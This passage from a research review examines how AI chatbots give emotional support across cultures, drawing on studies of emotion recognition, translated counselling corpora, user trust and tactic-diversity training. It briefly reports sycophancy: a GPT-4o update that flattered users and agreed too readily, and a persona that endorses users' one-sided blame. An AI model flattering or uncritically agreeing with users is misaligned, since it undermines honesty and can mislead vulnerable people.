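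English has a similar advantage when models recognise other people's emotions. For *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), Dai, Shen and colleagues collected 1,166 short written scenarios and 400 with pictures, in seven languages. At least five native speakers of each language labelled the emotion in every scenario, choosing from 14. The labels may differ between cultures because white lanterns, for example, may suggest mourning to a viewer in East Asia and celebration to someone elsewhere.

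On the written scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, agreeing with native speakers 47 percent of the time. It reached 58 percent in English and 36 percent in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a wider gap, with 62 percent in English and 30 percent in Japanese. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only scenarios for which three models had predicted different emotions in different languages.

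The researchers tested two models with instructions in different languages. When the pictures and text were in Japanese, Gemma 3 was right 30 percent of the time with Japanese instructions, 39 percent with Arabic instructions and 44 percent with English instructions.

On the written scenarios, models chose sadness and embarrassment less often than Japanese annotators did, by about 20 percentage points of all answers, and generally favoured more agitated emotions. This error matters particularly for support, because a model that mistakes quiet sadness for a more agitated emotion is unlikely to respond well to it.

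### A new nationality for an old persona

Developers who need support dialogue in another language often start from the English material they have. Xu and Abdullah (2026) tested one of the simplest methods in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*. They took 12 clinically validated English descriptions of depressed patients from earlier research and changed only the nationality and language. GPT-4o mini then played a therapist interviewing each patient in English, Mandarin, Hindi or Bengali.

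Each description came with a score on the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. Five judge models, which did not see the scores, compared the 12 patients in all 66 possible pairs and picked the more depressed patient in each pair. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, leaving out ties.

| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 92.4 |
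| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.4 | 80.3 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 98.2 | 84.6 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 75.8 | 65.4 | 45.5 |

Every judge did best in English. Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing two labels is not enough to convey a patient's condition in another language, though they acknowledge that the weaker results in other languages may reflect flaws in the judges as well as in the dialogues.

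The differences between languages seem to come mainly from the judges. Llama did worse than chance on the Bengali dialogues, but GPT-4o mini ranked the same patients correctly 92 percent of the time, so most of the signs of severity must still have been in the text. GPT-4o mini's results in English and Mandarin differed by only six pairs out of 66. A difference that small could easily be noise, and the study had no human raters or significance tests.

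There is still good reason to distrust the method, because a simulated Bengali patient who describes depression just as an American would might be easy to rank but quite unlike a real patient in Dhaka. The experiment also concerns only how patients express distress. Nobody counted the therapist's tactics in the four languages, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o mini consoles a Bengali speaker differently from an American.

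### Conversations recorded in Japanese

KokoroChat is a collection of text counselling sessions role-played by professional and trainee counsellors in Japan, who played both counsellor and client. It contains 6,589 hour-long sessions with about 91 messages each, compared with about 30 in an ESConv chat. After each session, whoever played the client rated it on 20 items. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (Suzuki, Qi and Inaba, 2026) calls it the largest counselling corpus written by people.

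KokoroChat's main advantage is that the supporters' habits, such as holding back advice or leaving a feeling unnamed, are Japanese from the start. They don't come from a translation or an American textbook, except for whatever the supporters' own training drew on. But the clients were also counsellors, who know how a session should go and may be more cooperative and better at describing their feelings than someone who has never asked for help before. KokoroChat also records how professionals give support, so it can't show how Japanese friends comfort each other.

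Suzuki and colleagues then had three models translate the sessions into English and Chinese, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the three versions and wrote a final one. Seven sessions are missing from the English set and 24 from the Chinese one because they set off the models' safety filters. The missing sessions are a tiny share of the total, but probably not a random one, since the filters would react most to the gravest conversations.

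In the translations, much of a style can depend on a single word. In one session, the client wants attention but doesn't want others to notice. In one model's English version, the client doesn't want to show "my uncool side", and in the final version this becomes "a pathetic side of myself". The first sounds like mild embarrassment and the second like contempt. A counsellor would answer them differently, and chatbots trained on the two versions would learn different exchanges.

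People who compared the translations preferred those from the combined method, but they chose without seeing the Japanese. They could judge how natural the English sounded, but not whether it kept the original degree of politeness or distance. They might have preferred a translation that made a reserved Japanese counsellor sound like a chatty American one. The translating models were also instructed to use "polite and natural expressions that are appropriate for a counseling context", which encourages a conventional counselling voice.

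### English conversations in other languages

In *I Understand How You Feel*, Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to translate ESConv into Japanese and combined it with an existing Japanese version of EmpatheticDialogues. Three bilingual annotators gave the translations an average of 5.63 out of 7 for qualities that included cultural appropriateness, but agreement between the annotators was only fair.

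A good translation keeps the supporter's tactics, which is a problem for the Japanese version of ESConv because its questions, reassurances and self-disclosures are those of the coached crowdworkers who wrote the original in English. A model trained on this version could learn to write excellent Japanese but validate people when those crowdworkers would have.

Pang and colleagues gave models a person's message and asked whether the next reply should validate the feeling. Native speakers made the same judgement for 200 of the messages, chosen so that validation was right in half of them. The reported recall and precision imply that Llama 3.1 8B chose validation in about 96 percent of the English cases and 97 percent of the Japanese ones. The human judges did so in about 63 and 71 percent.

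GPT-4.1 nano called for validation less often, in about 45 percent of cases in both languages. After seeing three worked examples, it did so in about 81 percent of the English cases and 88 percent of the Japanese ones. These are small models, but their tendency to call for validation isn't limited to English. The test can't show what suits Japanese users, because much of the Japanese material began as English conversation. The researchers mention *aizuchi*, the short sounds and words with which Japanese listeners show that they are following. These often serve the same purpose as a full validating sentence in English, and a corpus translated from English will contain few of them.

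Translated datasets can contain more obvious errors. In *SEADIALOGUES*, Al Kautsar, Candra and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system for users in Dubai that refers to places in Cambridge. Instead of translating, they had models write 32,000 everyday chats in eight Southeast Asian languages, using names, dishes and places that people had selected for each country.

This gives the chats local content, but their structure is less local. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 300 scenarios with blanks in them, such as a family trip to some destination, so the same scenario can be set in the rice paddies of Ubud for Indonesia and somewhere else for Thailand. Conversations written by GPT-4o mini scored between 2.97 and 3.00 out of 3 for cultural relevance in all eight languages. Scores so close to the maximum can't distinguish a Thai way of talking from a generic chat with Thai food in it. A support corpus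 built this way could likewise mention the right festivals and still validate, paraphrase and advise in every reply.

### Writing with an American accent

Even people who never ask a chatbot for comfort may pick up its style through writing tools. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own countries. Each participant wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks off. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o while typing.

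The model was given the topic but not the writer's country. It always suggested pizza or sushi first for a food, and Christmas first for a festival. Indians who described Diwali without suggestions wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. With suggestions, they wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and warmth. These descriptions contained nothing false, but they could have been about almost any holiday.

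The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Indians with suggestions moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the unaided Americans, while Americans with suggestions moved only 0.12 towards the unaided Indians. Agarwal and colleagues take this difference as a sign of a Western bias in the model. But the model also wrote more of the Indians' text (about 53 percent, compared with 42 percent for the Americans), which may explain part of the difference.

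Of the four tasks, writing an email is the closest to social dialogue, and it doesn't require any mention of food or festivals. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American emails 83 percent of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60 percent of the time when they had suggestions. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 55 percent of the time, so the suggestions removed most of the detectable difference between the two groups. The 60 percent figure is imprecise because it is based on 65 emails, but the drop is large.

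The experiment used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so it is best read as early evidence that AI suggestions can make people's writing styles more alike. The writers' styles converged even though they rejected most of the suggestions. Someone who writes a condolence letter with such a tool could well adopt its way of expressing sympathy, although the study didn't test condolence letters.

### Telling a model about the user

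These differences may not matter much if a model adapts once it knows who it is talking to. GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions when the text already mentioned something Indian. A model that follows such hints could suit each user better than any fixed style, and better than many human helpers from another culture.

Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) tested this with health questions in *CCBENCH*. They created 60 fictional users with Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali or Vietnamese backgrounds. Each user accepted some of their culture's values and rejected others, chosen at random, so that the test didn't assume everyone from a culture shares all its values. One user might want the family's elders involved in a medical decision, while another from the same background might not. The users revealed these preferences over 18 conversations, without naming their country, and then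 asked 52 real questions from health forums.

The "follow" columns show how often a reply accommodated a norm the user accepted, and the "avoid" columns show how often it respected the user's rejection of a norm. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Follow: no background | Follow: earlier chats | Follow: norms stated | Avoid: no background | Avoid: earlier chats | Avoid: norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
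| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 23.7 | 38.2 | 46.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 90B | 1.8 | 2.6 | 14.5 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 25.5 |

Hints in earlier conversations had little effect. Stating the user's preferences outright made the models many times more likely to follow them, but even the best model did so only about a quarter of the time. The "avoid" scores look better mainly because an ordinary reply contains no Afghan or Nepali customs. Even a model given no information about the user scored up to 47 percent.

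The last column shows a risk of stereotyping. DeepSeek and Llama became worse at respecting a user's rejection of a norm once they had the full list, even though the list said the user rejected it. Mentioning the custom may have been enough to make them apply it.

The benchmark probably understates how well the models do. An average Chinese persona accepts about eight norms and rejects about eight more, and a sensible answer to one question about a rash wouldn't reflect all sixteen. GPT-5.2 both wrote the checklists and marked the replies. It agreed with human annotators on only 62 to 64 percent of the replies they checked, while the annotators agreed with each other on 74 percent. The low scores are therefore a rough guide, but the gain from stating the norms is too large to be explained by marking errors. Models adapt when they are told what the user wants, but they are poor at working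 it out themselves.

### When a model assumes too much

A bare statement of identity can have the opposite effect, with the model inferring more from it than the user said. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant", "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher", to the start of about 1,300 social media posts from people in distress, most of whom expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm. None of the original posts mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, disability or immigration status, so nothing in them linked the distress to those identities. Six models responded to every version.

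On conventional measures of safety, the poster's identity made little difference, and models recognised suicide risk and pointed to crisis services about equally often for everyone. But some models attributed the poster's distress to their identity. On one set of posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 8.7 percent of replies to members of marginalised groups and 0.3 percent of replies to members of majority groups. For immigrants, the figure was 34 percent on that set and 14 percent on the other main set.

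One person wrote about recovering from surgery and worrying about the rent. When the message included "I'm White", the reply mentioned "financial worries". When it included "I'm an immigrant", the reply mentioned "your immigration status" at the same point in the sentence and left out the worry about rent. The two replies are equally warm, and a count of tactics would label both as paraphrasing.

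If such a guess is correct, some people would feel that the model had understood something they hadn't managed to say. Others would have to correct a wrong guess about their lives at a very bad moment. Goel and colleagues didn't ask users about their reactions, so their study doesn't show which was more common. Most replies contained no such guess, and one of the six models almost never made one.

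Across all six models, such explanations appeared in 1.9 percent of replies to members of marginalised groups on one of the two main sets of posts and 3.6 percent on the other. Instructions that the researchers developed with a clinician reduced the rates to 0.3 and 0.8 percent, but also made the models engage less with identity in general. That may be a loss for people who mentioned their identity because it mattered to them.

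The models in the two studies seem to make opposite mistakes, giving too little weight to what users have said about their preferences and too much to a label. A good supporter would address both problems by asking a question such as "Is that part of what's weighing on you?", which leaves the answer to the person. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that chatbots seldom ask questions, and this may be making cultural mistakes more likely.

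Some developers instead train a model for a particular culture. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for South Africa, fine-tuned on dialogue that reworks cognitive behavioural therapy around Ubuntu, a philosophy in which a person's well-being depends on the community's. Some changes are superficial, such as greeting people with "Sawubona" or calling them "Mama" or "Tata". Others change the therapy itself, which focuses less on the individual's own thoughts and more on their ties to others.

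Clinical psychologists reviewed the model, but ordinary users haven't tried it yet. It could suit many South Africans far better than an imported chatbot. But it could also annoy a user in Johannesburg who doesn't want to hear about ancestors or the Bible, so it too would need a way to identify each user's preferences.

### Bias from human text and narrowing from model-written text

English-heavy training data could make a chatbot culturally biased even if people had written all of it. A model that learns mostly from people consoling each other in English will tend to console as English speakers do, and it may still do so when it writes in Japanese. The suggestions of pizza and Christmas look like this kind of bias. Model-written dialogue would add to the problem only if it strengthened the bias or removed styles found in the human text. Styles that are already rare in a language with few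 recorded conversations would be the easiest to lose.

The six models in the emotion survey described European Americans wrongly, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that chatbots behave like Americans. The direction of their errors suggests an assistant's friendliness. Preference tuning or fine-tuning on earlier assistants' replies could have produced this pattern, but the study didn't look into causes.

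PsyDial and SimPsyDial, compared earlier, are both in Chinese, so the language of the conversation can't explain why GPT-4 gave so much more advice than the human counsellors. GPT-4 may have picked up the habit from English text, but the English-speaking supporters in ESConv also gave far less advice than GPT-4 did, so imitating English-language support wouldn't explain the difference here. GPT-4's prompt and the shorter conversations are likelier reasons.

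In the Japanese version of ESConv, a translated dataset, the support tactics were chosen by people writing in English, and the Japanese wording was chosen by a model. If a chatbot trained on it seemed foreign to Japanese users, either the tactics or the wording could be responsible.

Researchers could separate the effects of culture, translation and model authorship by fine-tuning copies of one base model on different Japanese datasets. One copy would learn from KokoroChat, another from English counselling sessions translated into Japanese, and a third from sessions that a model wrote in Japanese on KokoroChat's topics. A fourth would learn from KokoroChat after a model had translated it into English and back, to show the effect of translation alone. Japanese users could then rate the replies without knowing their source, while researchers counted the tactics used in each reply. Nobody appears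 to have published such a test.

The cause of the uniform style affects how developers should address a shortage of data. If the cause is mostly English-language habits, good generated dialogue corrected by native speakers might help fill the gap. But if the cause is the generating model, adding thousands more of its conversations in Japanese or Bengali would make the problem worse.

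## User trust in a uniform empathic style

Most readers like chatbots' replies, whatever causes their uniform style. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed experiments in which people rated consoling messages from models and from other people. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 effects analysed in the review favoured the models, with an average Hedges' g of 0.54.

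Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen model reply would beat a randomly chosen human one with a probability of

Φ(0.54/√2) ≈ 0.65,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The human reply would still win about one time in three.

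### GPT-4 against crisis volunteers

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people. They wrote ten short accounts of personal experiences, five happy and five unhappy, and had GPT-4 write five replies to each. For the first two experiments, ten people recruited online also wrote replies, and the researchers kept the replies from the five people whom judges most often ranked among the most compassionate. For the other two, five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies.

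Participants read one GPT-4 reply and one human reply to each account, rated the compassion of both from 1 to 5, and picked the better one.

| Experiment | Participants | Human writers | Did participants know who wrote what? | GPT-4's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Selected online writers | No | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 197 | Selected online writers | Half did | 4.06 | 3.60 |
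| 3 | 247 | Crisis volunteers | Half did | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 58 | Crisis volunteers | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 |

The crisis volunteers did no better than the selected online writers. They normally talk to callers on the phone, but here they wrote to an imaginary person who couldn't answer, so they had little chance to use their training. The task fairly compares how well people write a single message, but it reveals little about who is better at helping someone through a crisis.

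In the fourth experiment, participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, with the largest gap on caring (3.24 to 2.69). These ratings accounted for part of its lead in compassion. But the items for understanding included paraphrasing what the person had said, and those for validation included agreeing with the person and validating their feelings. A chatbot that paraphrases and validates in nearly every reply will therefore score well on these items. The result shows that readers value these tactics when they see them, but not whether they would still value them after seeing them many times.

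The psychologist Mark Thornton's explanation for the high ratings would also account for some of the uniformity. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he compares a model's reply to the average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of a cow, which is usually closer than most of the individual guesses. Averaging removes the clumsy parts of human replies, and presumably the distinctive parts too. But unlike a cow's weight, the best reply to someone's bad news depends on who they are, so an averaged reply may offend almost nobody and still be second best for many people.

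### The same words under an AI label

Readers think less of a reply when they believe a machine wrote it. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes nine studies that Matan Rubin and colleagues published in 2025, with more than 6,000 participants. In the basic design, people wrote about an emotional experience and received a reply from a model. The researchers told half of them that another participant had written it. Those people found the reply more empathic.

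Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of these studies as a class project, using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4. Participants waited 60 seconds for their reply so that a human author would be believable. Among the 272 people left after exclusions, labelling the reply as human rather than AI raised ratings by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. Zhao's difference was between 0.7 and 0.9 points on a ten-point scale, depending on which of two inconsistent sets of averages in the write-up is correct. Both groups gave average ratings above 8, so people still rated the replies highly, though slightly lower, when they were labelled as AI.

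Rubin's team found that the AI label lowered ratings when the model claimed to share the person's feelings or to care, but made almost no difference when they had the model concentrate on understanding those feelings. Zhao found a similar pattern. People seem willing to believe that a machine has understood them but not that it is sorry for them. If so, the label should lower ratings less for an accurate paraphrase than for "I'm so sorry", though neither study tested individual tactics.

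People may see AI medical advice as less empathic even when a doctor is involved. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as written by an AI 0.27 standard deviations lower on empathy than advice labelled as written by a human. They rated advice labelled as written by a human and an AI together 0.26 lower. They found the advice equally easy to understand under all three labels.

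Labelling a reply as AI-written can cancel the models' advantage in making people feel heard. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) in which people wrote about a complex situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or a model. The researchers varied the real author and the label separately. People felt more heard when a model wrote the reply, and also when the reply was labelled as human-written. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by either author.

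Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that labels reduced GPT-4's lead by more than half but did not remove it. Its lead in compassion fell from 0.65 to 0.27 points against the online writers and from 0.83 to 0.38 against the crisis volunteers. Participants who saw the labels still picked GPT-4's reply 57 and 62 percent of the time. These participants judged replies to strangers, while Yin's participants judged replies to their own messages, which may be why the results differ. People probably find it easier to admire a machine's message to someone else than to feel comforted by one sent to them.

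Once people have read enough chatbot replies in a uniform style, they may recognise the opening validation and paraphrase as AI writing without being told. Rubin's team found that people rated a supposedly human reply lower the more they suspected an AI had edited it, although Zhao's smaller study found no reliable effect of this kind. If the suspicion matters, it could also hurt people who naturally console others in this style, since readers might mistake a sincere message for a generated one. These experiments varied the authorship label but not the style, so they don't show how often this happens.

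### Choosing a person but rating the chatbot higher

People tend to choose a human reply over a chatbot's when given the option, even though they rate the chatbot's replies higher when they choose those instead. Wenger and colleagues ran four studies in which participants picked a human or an AI responder and then received a real reply from the one they picked. In the first three, participants imagined situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. In the fourth, they described six experiences of their own.

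| Study | Participants | Human replies written by | Chose a human (%) | Lead of AI replies in ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 | Selected writers and crisis volunteers | 62.1 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 | Strangers recruited online | 58.4 | 0.26 |

The last column shows how much more heard people felt after an AI reply than after a human one, except in Study 1, where it combines several ratings of quality. The AI advantage shrank sharply in Study 3, which used the better human replies from the experiments by Ovsyannikova's team. Much of the advantage in the first two studies therefore came from a weak human comparison. None of the four studies compared AI replies with replies from a friend, the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to call a friend.

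Participants rated an AI reply only when they had chosen AI, so the ratings of AI and human replies cover different situations. Someone might choose AI for a bad day at work and a person for a bereavement, which would be harder to answer well. Random assignment, as in Yin's experiment, avoids this problem.

The preference for a human was modest, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time. In Rubin's studies, many people were willing to wait for a human reply when they could have had an AI reply at once. Some waited just to have a person read what they had written, without getting a reply, and a chatbot can't offer that by improving its style.

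Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies. Perceived effort correlated with feeling heard for both AI and human replies, but more strongly for human ones. Readers seem to take a long, detailed message as a sign of effort, even when they know that a program produced it in seconds.

### What ratings of separate replies leave out

Someone who reads only one reply can't notice that others follow the same plan. Participants in the first three of Ovsyannikova's experiments read ten GPT-4 replies each, and their average ratings were still high, which is some evidence that repetition isn't immediately off-putting. But each reply addressed a different imaginary person with a different story. The researchers also averaged each participant's ratings across all the stories, so the results don't show whether participants liked the tenth reply less than the first.

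An average across readers can also hide a badly served minority. GPT-4 Turbo's average rating of 4.18 out of 5 in the template study could mean that nearly everyone gave about 4, or that 80 percent of readers gave 4.6 and the other 20 percent gave 2.5 (0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 4.18). In the second case, a fifth of readers might have preferred the human reply. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check whether the same people keep giving low ratings.

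Zhan and colleagues found a link between stickiness, the reuse of tactics from one turn to the next, and users' willingness to use a chatbot again. This is the closest thing to direct evidence on repetition. In each of the 69 rated conversations, the user scored four statements from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these scores with stickiness and with the number of new tactics the chatbot introduced, using Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1.

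| Statement | ρ with stickiness | p | ρ with new tactics | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I was successful in completing the task | −0.155 | 0.204 | 0.008 | 0.946 |
| I was engaged in the conversation | −0.177 | 0.146 | 0.199 | 0.101 |
| I had a positive interaction with the AI | −0.172 | 0.157 | 0.067 | 0.586 |
| I would use this AI agent again | −0.287 | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.117 |

All the correlations point in the direction one would expect if repetition annoys people, but they are weak. With 69 conversations, a ρ of −0.287 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.49 to −0.05. The researchers also ran eight tests. If nothing were going on and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.017 is

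1 − (1 − 0.017)⁸ ≈ 0.13.

The ratings overlap, so the true chance is probably somewhat lower. But a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value of about 0.006 or lower, and this result does not meet that threshold.

Zhan and colleagues overstate the correlation when they call it direct evidence that repetition has consequences for users. Longer replies tend to have higher stickiness, so users may have disliked the length rather than the repetition. A user who rejects every suggestion may also get more suggestions and leave unhappy, in which case the unhappiness would precede the repetition. Saying "I would use this again" right after a conversation is different from coming back a week later.

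Zhan and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues (not the team behind ESConv) as finding that perceived empathy diminishes over the turns of a conversation. Repetition could cause this decline, but so could a chatbot losing track of the story, or problems that get harder to answer later in the conversation. A convincing test would randomly assign people to a repetitive or a varied version of the same model for several weeks, keep reply lengths equal, and record who returned.

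### Agreement that readers miss

Readers can also overlook what a reply does, even when they have several replies side by side. In *What Users Cannot See*, GPT-5.6 Luna answered each of nearly 3,000 Reddit posts three times, once with no role, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models scored the replies on nine behaviours, which fell into three groups. The examples below are possible replies to the person who lost the promotion to Dana, and the last two columns show the change from the version with no role, in standard deviations.

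| Group | What the reply does | Example | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Comforts the person and calms the feeling | "Anyone would be hurt." | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | Offers another way to see the situation | "One decision isn't a verdict on your work." | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | Agrees with the person's account of causes and blame | "Your manager obviously plays favourites." | +0.21 | −0.10 |

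Both roles made the model more soothing, but the friend took the user's side more often and the therapist questioned the user's account more. Taking the user's side can be appropriate, since the user's manager may really play favourites and a person who has been treated unfairly may need to hear that. But taking sides is risky when the chatbot has heard only one side and treats a guess as a fact.

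The researchers then showed 94 American adults a post with its three replies and asked them to mark the same behaviours. At least three people usually rated each reply. By majority vote, these raters found 86 percent of the soothing behaviours that two clinically trained annotators had both marked, 67 percent of the reframing and 60 percent of the endorsement. The endorsement figure is 18 cases out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be between 42 and 75 percent. The two trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so part of what the lay readers missed may be a matter of opinion.

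On a scale from 0 to 4, the three versions scored 2.73 for helpfulness with no role, 2.87 as a friend and 2.78 as a therapist, too close to tell apart. A developer who chose the version that readers found most helpful would not learn that the friend version agrees more readily.

Readers liked three different mixes of support about equally, so a developer could probably offer all three without losing approval. But the mixes had a lot in common. Each of the three soothing behaviours appeared in at least 80 percent of all replies, which suggests that this 2026 model used the same basic kinds of reassurance whatever role it played.

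### Who uses chatbots for support, and who trusts them

Many people already use chatbots for emotional support, though far more in some countries than in others. In *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in Italy, the United States and five other countries in November 2025. In those five, the share who had used a chatbot for emotional support was 59 percent in the United Kingdom, 49 percent in Spain, and about 20 percent in France, Germany and the Netherlands. The respondents belonged to an online survey panel and may well use chatbots more than the general population does, so the figures are a better guide to differences between countries than to use across any country's whole population.

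Users were most often aged 25 to 44 and tended to have more education and a higher social position than non-users. About half had used a chatbot to manage stress or anxiety, and 18 percent had used one for company when lonely. They rated constant availability as the greatest benefit (4.26 out of 5), followed by low cost (4.12) and the freedom to express feelings without being judged (4.10).

British and American users trusted chatbots more than users in continental Europe did, and Dutch users trusted them least. After the researchers controlled for age, religion, social position and similar traits, country accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in trust. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular person will trust a chatbot, as it is to the kind of comfort they want.

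In a second paper, *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, the same team (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasons for trust among 1,343 current users in the same seven countries. That is 28.9 percent of 4,641, exactly the share of users in the first survey, so these are almost certainly the same people. Users trusted a chatbot more if they thought it protected their privacy, adapted to them and seemed human in its understanding and feeling, and less if they thought it was biased.

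Two of these factors, adaptation to the user and bias, relate closely to style. A chatbot that gives everyone the same kind of reply should score poorly on adaptation. The bias scale covers whether the chatbot pushes a single viewpoint on well-being, along with prejudice about culture, religion, gender and sexuality. But the researchers combined these items into one score and asked about users' impressions, not about the replies. A user may feel that a chatbot has adapted to them because it remembers their sister's name, even if its tactics never change.

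Human qualities mattered more to trust in Britain and the United States than in continental Europe. Privacy mattered more to women than to men. Among people with more education or income, those who trusted chatbots more also used them more, but for older people and those of lower social position, use depended on practical benefits and had little to do with trust. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that people like a chatbot's manner. Someone who can't afford a therapist may put up with a tone they dislike because the chatbot is free and available at night.

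Both papers cover current users, so they may leave out people who tried a chatbot, disliked how it talked and gave up. Those people could say the most about why the style doesn't suit some users. The survey covered only Western Europe and the United States, so it can't show how users in Japan, India or South Africa feel about a style that may suit them less.

Trust doesn't guarantee benefit either. The second paper cites a large randomised trial in which up to 79 percent of participants followed a model's advice after a single 20-minute session. Two to three weeks later, following the advice had not measurably improved their well-being.

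### Complaints about too much warmth and too little

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT in response to complaints about both too much warmth and too little. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users objected that the model flattered them and agreed too readily. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users protested that they had lost a warmer companion. Within days, OpenAI restored paying users' access to GPT-4o, and it soon made GPT-5 friendlier. In March 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer unsolicited soothing phrases, such as telling users to take a breath, after users complained about them.

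These episodes show that one default tone can't suit everyone. Some users want a cooler chatbot and others a warmer one, so a change that pleases one group is likely to annoy the other. The episodes don't show how many users wanted each change, because people who complain online are not a representative sample. The complaints also raised different problems, since flattery is a matter of honesty, while an unwanted "take a breath" may be a good line said to someone who was already calm.

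Users of mental health chatbots also complain about sameness. In studies that Amat-Lefort and colleagues review, users named generic replies and the lack of memory between sessions among the main shortcomings. Some put a lot of work into prompts and personas to get ChatGPT to answer in a way that suited them.

In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), Zheng, Gui and colleagues gave 22 lonely people a website for building their own chatbots and followed them for seven to ten days. Participants could describe themselves and the companion they wanted, then choose from 70 voices and 77 avatars. Some built a companion to lean on, while others built one that would help them confront a source of stress, discuss ideas with them or mirror them. The researchers designed the site to encourage people to try new personas, which partly explains the variety. The group was also too small to show how common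 each preference is.

Still, these participants wanted more than one kind of support, and the same person could want different kinds on different days. Letting users choose from several personas helps only those who know what kind of support they want and can describe it.

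## Training a model to vary its support: the MINT experiment

Users who can't describe the support they want depend on the chatbot to vary its replies. Zhan and colleagues tried to train two small models to do this with MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training). It rewards a model for replying with empathy and for using different tactics from those in the supporter's previous turn. It directly targets the stickiness that the team had measured in older chatbots.

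### How the training works

MINT is a form of reinforcement learning, and each step goes as follows:

1. The model reads a conversation up to the user's latest message and writes eight possible replies.
2. A program labels each sentence with any of the ten tactics from the template study.
3. A separate model scores the quality of each reply.
4. A formula scores how far the reply's tactics differ from those in the supporter's previous turn.
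5. Training makes replies with above-average total scores more likely and the others less likely.

The training material was the 322 chatbot conversations from the stickiness study, which contain 1,719 supporter turns. The new model uses the chatbots' turns only as conversation to continue and as tactics to move away from, not as examples to imitate.

The quality scores come from a model that Zhang, Eack and Chen trained on about 34,000 pairs of replies (*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, 2025). They collected more than 26,000 messages from counselling clients and had four models from a pool of 20 answer each one as a therapist. GPT-4o then rated the answers on seven principles, including empathy, safety and encouraging clients to explore their own thoughts. Two psychotherapists checked 200 pairs, and one agreed with GPT-4o's preference in 184 and the other in 170.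 This agreement is reassuring about quality, but the scores still reflect one model's ranking of other models' replies.

### Novelty and breadth

To compare two turns, MINT first turns the labels into shares. If c(k) is the number of sentences with tactic k, its share is

Q(k) = (c(k) + 0.1) / (total labels + 1).

The extra 0.1 for each of the ten tactics stops any share from being zero, which would make the next formula break down. With P as the same shares for the previous turn, the novelty score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

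D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(k) ln [ Q(k) / P(k) ],

capped at 5. Zhan and colleagues also tested a score for breadth within a turn, the Shannon entropy of the shares, with natural logarithms.

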